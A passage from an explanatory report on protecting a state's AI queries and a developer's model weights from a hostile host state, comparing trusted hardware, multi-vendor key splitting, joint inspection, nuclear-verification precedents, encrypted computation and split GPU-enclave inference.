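The factory is the hardest of these problems, because few countries can make advanced processors. Large processors increasingly consist of several small chips on a common silicon base. *2.5D Root of Trust* (2026) proposes putting the trusted part in this base, which factories can make with old processes, such as 65 or 90 nanometres. A state could have a trusted domestic factory make the base and buy the fast chips from anyone. All traffic between the chips goes through the base, where monitors check each read or write against a list of rules and block any that break them, such as an attempt to copy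 a key into shared memory. (Engineers also call this base an interposer, but it is unrelated to the attackers' circuit boards.) The design limits what a compromised chip can send elsewhere. It does not prevent H from opening the package, and the untrusted chips still do the arithmetic on U's draft.

A more ambitious project, the Trustless TEE Initiative, aims to build enclaves that don't require trusting Intel, AMD or the host. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes its plans, which include a signing chip and a way to inspect finished chips without breaking them. The signing chip stores no key and instead regenerates it from tiny irregularities in the silicon, which probing tends to destroy. This chip alone is a four-year programme, and the full enclave still needs a feasibility study.

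### Requiring two vendors

U and D could also set up the system so that H would have to break two vendors' products instead of one. Suppose that at any given time H has a 20% chance of being able to break Intel's enclaves and an independent 20% chance of being able to break AMD's.

| How the enclaves hold the secret | Chance that H gets it |
|---|---|
| All of it in an Intel enclave | 20% |
| Half in each, so that H needs both | 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% |
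| A full copy in each | 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36% |

The messaging service Signal uses the second arrangement to protect the keys to its users' backups. *Secret Key Recovery in a Global-Scale End-to-End Encryption System* (Connell, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes how Signal splits each key between Intel enclaves in Microsoft's cloud, AMD enclaves in Google's and Amazon's Nitro enclaves in Amazon's own. An attacker must break all three types of enclave and all three clouds. Recovering a key takes a user 365 milliseconds, and the servers cost a quarter of a US cent per user per year. When the paper appeared, Signal was already using part of the system for millions of users.

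D could store K the same way for very little money. But K has to come together somewhere before the model can run. Say it does so in a server with an Intel processor and NVIDIA GPUs, and that H has a 10% chance of breaking the GPUs' protection. The weights are in plain form in the GPUs, and both K and U's draft pass through the processor, so breaking either product is enough:

1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 28%.

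The AMD enclave that guards half of K does not change this figure, because H can wait until the server has put K together and then take the secrets from the server.

The assumption of independence is also doubtful. Connell and colleagues rely on vendors fixing most flaws quickly, so that an attacker seldom has a working attack on several enclaves at once. But in September 2025, Fabricked and the flaw in Intel's live migration were both still unpatched on at least some servers. A host that knew of both could have broken into either vendor's enclaves that month. With an interposer, H doesn't need a new flaw for each vendor. If H is certain to succeed against each machine, the chance that it opens both is 1 × 1 rather than 0.2 × 0.2.

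The US government could also give orders to all three of Signal's vendors and all three clouds. Splitting a key between an American and a Chinese enclave would at least require two rival governments to cooperate, although Hygon based its first processors on AMD's design, so some flaws could affect both. Every extra vendor can also block the service. Signal's users need all three parts to recover a key, and if three governments each held a part, U would lose the model whenever one of them withheld it.

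Asking one server for reports from two vendors helps less than it seems. TEE.fail combined a forged Intel report with a genuine NVIDIA report from another machine, and both passed verification. D would do better to encrypt the weights so that only the GPU can decrypt them. H would then gain nothing from breaking the processor's enclave, and D would depend on NVIDIA alone. U could also encrypt its draft so that only the GPU could decrypt it, if NVIDIA built a GPU that could run the encrypted connection itself.

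### Guarding the servers together

Since H can open any server in its building, U and D need a way to know that the approved machines stay closed. They first need a list of those machines. *TEE Anchor* describes a simple way to make one, in which an organisation signs the permanent identifier of every processor it guards. U's computers then compare the identifier in each attestation report with the signed list. This check adds about five milliseconds and works with Intel, AMD and Arm processors. The identifier stays the same when a firmware update changes the signing key, so inspectors do not have to return after each update.

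H's signature would not reassure U, so a joint commission of U, D and H could sign instead. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of independent organisations, already keeps a shared register of processors and their locations. Its members can inspect a machine before listing it, and a majority must approve each addition. Under majority voting, H and D could outvote U, so the commission should require unanimity to add a machine and let any member remove one.

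Guards are not expensive compared with GPUs. One post that somebody must occupy day and night needs

168 hours ÷ 40 hours = 4.2 full-time people,

or five or six with holidays and illness. If U and D each kept two people at the cage with the servers, they would employ about 22 guards to protect 840 GPUs. Each party could put its own numbered seals on the racks and send camera pictures to its own capital. Repairs are more awkward, because a technician has to break the seals with everyone watching. It may be easier to leave failed servers switched off and buy spares.

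Seals and cameras can fail, so inspectors should also take boards away and examine them. Suppose H has altered one of U's 105 servers and the inspectors pick ten at random each month. They have a 9.5% chance of finding it in a given month. Over a year, the chance is

1 − (95 ÷ 105)¹² ≈ 70%.

H can fit or remove a DDRop board in minutes. The inspectors must therefore choose what to examine on the spot, and the seals must show whether anyone has been there since the last visit. D would want to erase or destroy any part that might still hold its keys before U's laboratory gets it.

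These visits should be routine. Demanding one would amount to accusing the state that hosts U's model, which U might hesitate to do. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand an inspection of a suspect site, but according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), nobody has ever carried one out.

### The precedent of nuclear warheads

Arms control experts have dealt with a very similar problem. An inspector wants proof that a sealed container holds a nuclear warhead, but the warhead's design is secret. The owner will not allow the inspector's instruments near it because they might record secret details. The inspector suspects that the owner's instruments would give whatever result the owner wants. In a description of its arms control research, the UK government says both sides must accept that any equipment meets an agreed specification, cannot collect sensitive information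 and performs only agreed tasks.

Britain, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which does not, began building such a device in 2007. They called it an information barrier. Their 2010 paper, *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative*, describes two prototypes, one built in each country from a joint design. A detector measures the gamma rays from the container, and a box of electronics compares them with the declared material. A green light means the material is there, and a red light means it is absent or there is too little of it. The box shows nothing else and deletes the measurements immediately.

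The inspector sees only a coloured light and has to trust the box that produces it, so the designers made the box easy to take apart, with standard electronic parts in separate modules. Before a measurement, the inspector can ask the host to swap any module and can take the removed one away for study. After the measurement, the inspector may examine every module except the one that processed the data.

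In June 2009 the two countries tried the device in a mock weapons laboratory in Norway. They swapped roles, so Norway played the nuclear power and British inspectors followed the dismantling of a mock bomb containing radioactive cobalt. The host supplied all the equipment in the secure area, and its staff took the measurements while the inspectors watched. The device worked, but nobody authenticated the host's equipment during the exercise, and that is the step that matters most for U.

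A second exercise, in Britain in December 2010, went worse for the inspectors. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) reports that the hosts withheld the building's plans and would not explain how the container was made. The Norwegian inspectors could not judge whether the seals would work or whether the host could fool the detector, and they left with an incomplete picture of the site. The two governments concluded that both sides must protect the equipment at every stage, from arrival to removal, and that only clear procedures agreed in advance protect either side if the other changes its behaviour.

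By 2012 the device could measure plutonium, and the team tested it on samples at Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland. The device checked only whether the ratio of two kinds of plutonium was above an agreed threshold. If the threshold were 10 to 1, an inspector could not tell a sample at 11 to 1 from one at 15 to 1, because both would produce a green light. Eight years after the project began, Norway and the United Kingdom were still working out how to interpret the light when they did not know what was in the container.

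| | Information barrier | Server that runs D's model |
|---|---|---|
| What comes out | A red or green light | Thousands of words a second |
| Parts | Standard modules that inspectors can examine | Chips with billions of transistors |
| The secret afterwards | The device deletes it at once | The weights stay loaded for months |
| Who designs it | Both states together | A vendor, usually in a third state |

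Two states needed years to agree on a box with two lights, so they are unlikely to build a jointly trusted AI server soon. A joint team could instead design a simple machine to replace D's key service, which does little more than check reports and release K. Each state would have its own copy. The practice of swapping parts would also work well for servers. H could supply ten spare memory modules for every server, and U's inspectors could decide at random which to install and which to take home.

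### Trusted hardware in proposals for AI treaties

Researchers studying how states could verify an agreement to limit AI face the same difficulty. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding a mechanism to AI chips that would act as a neutral inspector, checking that a computation follows agreed rules and sending the other state only the result, much like the green light. The proposal requires enclosures that could resist "even highly-motivated nation states". Such an enclosure around U's servers would also stop H from fitting an interposer, but current servers have nothing like it.

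Related papers suggest that the wait will be long. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) concludes that mechanisms of this kind are possible in principle but may take several years to develop and deploy. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a state might spend billions of dollars to defeat the checks. An enclave that can be broken with $159 worth of parts is far from adequate against a state with that budget.

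Inspecting a data centre is also harder than inspecting a nuclear plant. Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, but a computation leaves no physical trace. U's inspectors might find an interposer, but they could not establish afterwards whether H had read the draft. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that chips, unlike uranium, do not set off radiation detectors at a border, and that the nuclear system took decades to build and still has significant gaps. It also quotes a more hopeful researcher, Baker, who thinks that with the right preparations the difficulties would be no worse than those nuclear arms control overcame.

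States would probably pay for a new kind of chip only to prevent a danger they feared as much as nuclear weapons, and these proposals address such a danger. Keeping trade drafts private would not justify the expense. If states did adopt such chips for a treaty, U could benefit from them at little extra cost.

### Computing without decrypting

Homomorphic encryption would make most of these precautions unnecessary for U's questions, because H would never have them in readable form. In a toy version, U's secret key is 1,001. To encrypt a digit, U adds some random tens and a random multiple of the key. The digit 3 might become 3 + 10 + 7 × 1,001 = 7,020, and 2 might become 2 + 20 + 4 × 1,001 = 4,026. H can add or multiply these without knowing the key. To decrypt, U divides by 1,001 and reads the last digit of the remainder:

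7,020 + 4,026 leaves 35, so the sum is 5.

7,020 × 4,026 leaves 286, so the product is 6.

The random tens grow with every multiplication. If H then multiplies by an encrypted 4, such as 4 + 30 + 5 × 1,001 = 5,039, the remainder is 715 and U reads 5 instead of 4, the last digit of 6 × 4. Real systems have to clean up the numbers before this happens, which takes a lot of computing. Moon, Yoo and colleagues reported in 2024 that their system THOR needed about ten minutes on one GPU to run BERT-base on 128 tokens. BERT-base has 110 million weights and does not generate text, so it could not write the ministry an answer.

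Secure multi-party computation divides the secret among several computers instead. Suppose one of U's numbers is 5 and the model has to multiply it by 3. U sends 12 to one server and −7 to another. They calculate 36 and −21, and U adds the results to get 15. Each server sees only a random-looking number. D can split its weights the same way, but the servers must then exchange messages whenever they multiply two split numbers. A language model requires billions of these multiplications. Dong, Lu and colleagues reported in 2023 that their three-server system PUMA took about five minutes per token with LLaMA-7B, which has seven billion weights.

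At that speed, an answer of 1,000 tokens takes three and a half days. A model with a trillion weights is 143 times larger, and if the cost grew in proportion, each token would take

5 × 143 = 715 minutes, or about 12 hours.

Newer systems are probably faster than these two, but even a thousandfold improvement would leave U waiting 43 seconds for each token. Many of the largest models save computation by using only some of their weights for each token. Because the choice of weights reveals something about the text, an encrypted calculation has to use all of them or do extra computation to hide the choice. Batan Arachchige and colleagues note that developers must usually modify a model before these methods can run it.

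The two methods require different kinds of trust. With homomorphic encryption, U can keep its questions secret without trusting any chip outside its own offices, but it cannot tell whether H ran the right model. The simplest form also lets H use the weights unencrypted, so it suits a host that owns the model. With multi-party computation, U and D must trust the servers' operators not to combine the numbers they hold. Three states that distrust one another would be good operators, and no single state would hold anything worth stealing, unlike the hosts in an ordinary consortium.

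For now, U could use either method for small jobs, such as checking whether a name appears on another state's sanctions list without revealing the name, but not for running a frontier model.

### Splitting the work with an ordinary GPU

A hybrid method keeps U's text in an enclave on the main processor and sends only disguised numbers to an unprotected GPU. In the earlier example, the numbers 3 and 5 with weights 2 and −1 give 1. The enclave adds a secret mask of 40 and 70 and sends 43 and 75. The GPU returns 2 × 43 − 75 = 11. The mask alone gives 2 × 40 − 70 = 10, which the enclave subtracts to get 1. The enclave itself does the remaining steps, which need no large tables of weights.

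*Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind called Talaria, whose enclave never receives the weights. Talaria has the GPU process a set of known masks in advance, then mixes the results in secret proportions. In the paper's tests, an attacker who could reconstruct over 97.5% of the tokens without the masks reconstructed 1.34% on average with them, and the model's answers did not change.

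The masks as described still leave a gap. In the toy example, let the known mask be 4 and 7, for which the GPU returned 2 × 4 − 7 = 1, and let the secret proportion be 10. H sees 43 and 75 and knows that the mask is some multiple of 4 and 7, so it calculates

7 × 43 − 4 × 75 = 1.

The mask cancels out, and H learns that seven times U's first number minus four times the second is 1. A real list has thousands of entries, and the number of such facts H learns is the length of the list minus the number of known masks. Adding known masks reduces that number but reveals more about D's weights to the enclave. Masks made only by combining known masks cannot cover the whole range of possibilities when there are fewer known masks than entries in the list, although Huang and colleagues say that theirs do.

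SpliTEE, the system by Batan Arachchige and colleagues, adds random noise to the numbers instead. If the noise is too large, rounding loses digits of the original numbers. On a machine that keeps seven digits, for example, adding 1,000,000 to 3.141593 and subtracting it again leaves 3. With carefully chosen noise, a trained attacker recovered no more of a prompt than an unrelated prompt would have revealed. SpliTEE ran models with three and four billion weights nearly twice as fast as an Intel enclave alone, but even twice the speed of a processor working alone would be slow for a frontier model.

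Both systems assume that H runs the calculation honestly and only observes the data that passes through it. A hostile state might instead return false results and study how the enclave reacts. Slalom, the 2019 system on which SpliTEE builds, can catch false results with a quick random check. All these designs also rely on the enclave, which H can open with an interposer, as it can any other enclave.

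They help only when H and D are the same party, because the weights are on an ordinary GPU that H can read. But they free U from having to trust NVIDIA's confidential mode, and D could serve U from GPUs it already has.

U might be tempted to replace the enclave with a computer in its own ministry, which would free it from trusting any vendor's attestation. But the two halves have to exchange numbers about four times per layer. With 80 layers and a delay of 10 milliseconds for each exchange, one token would take

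80 × 4 × 10 = 3,200 milliseconds.

D would object too, because U's computer would see the true numbers going into and coming out of each table of weights. With lists of 3,072 entries, as in Llama-3.2-3B, about 3,072 different tokens would give U enough equations to solve for the tables.
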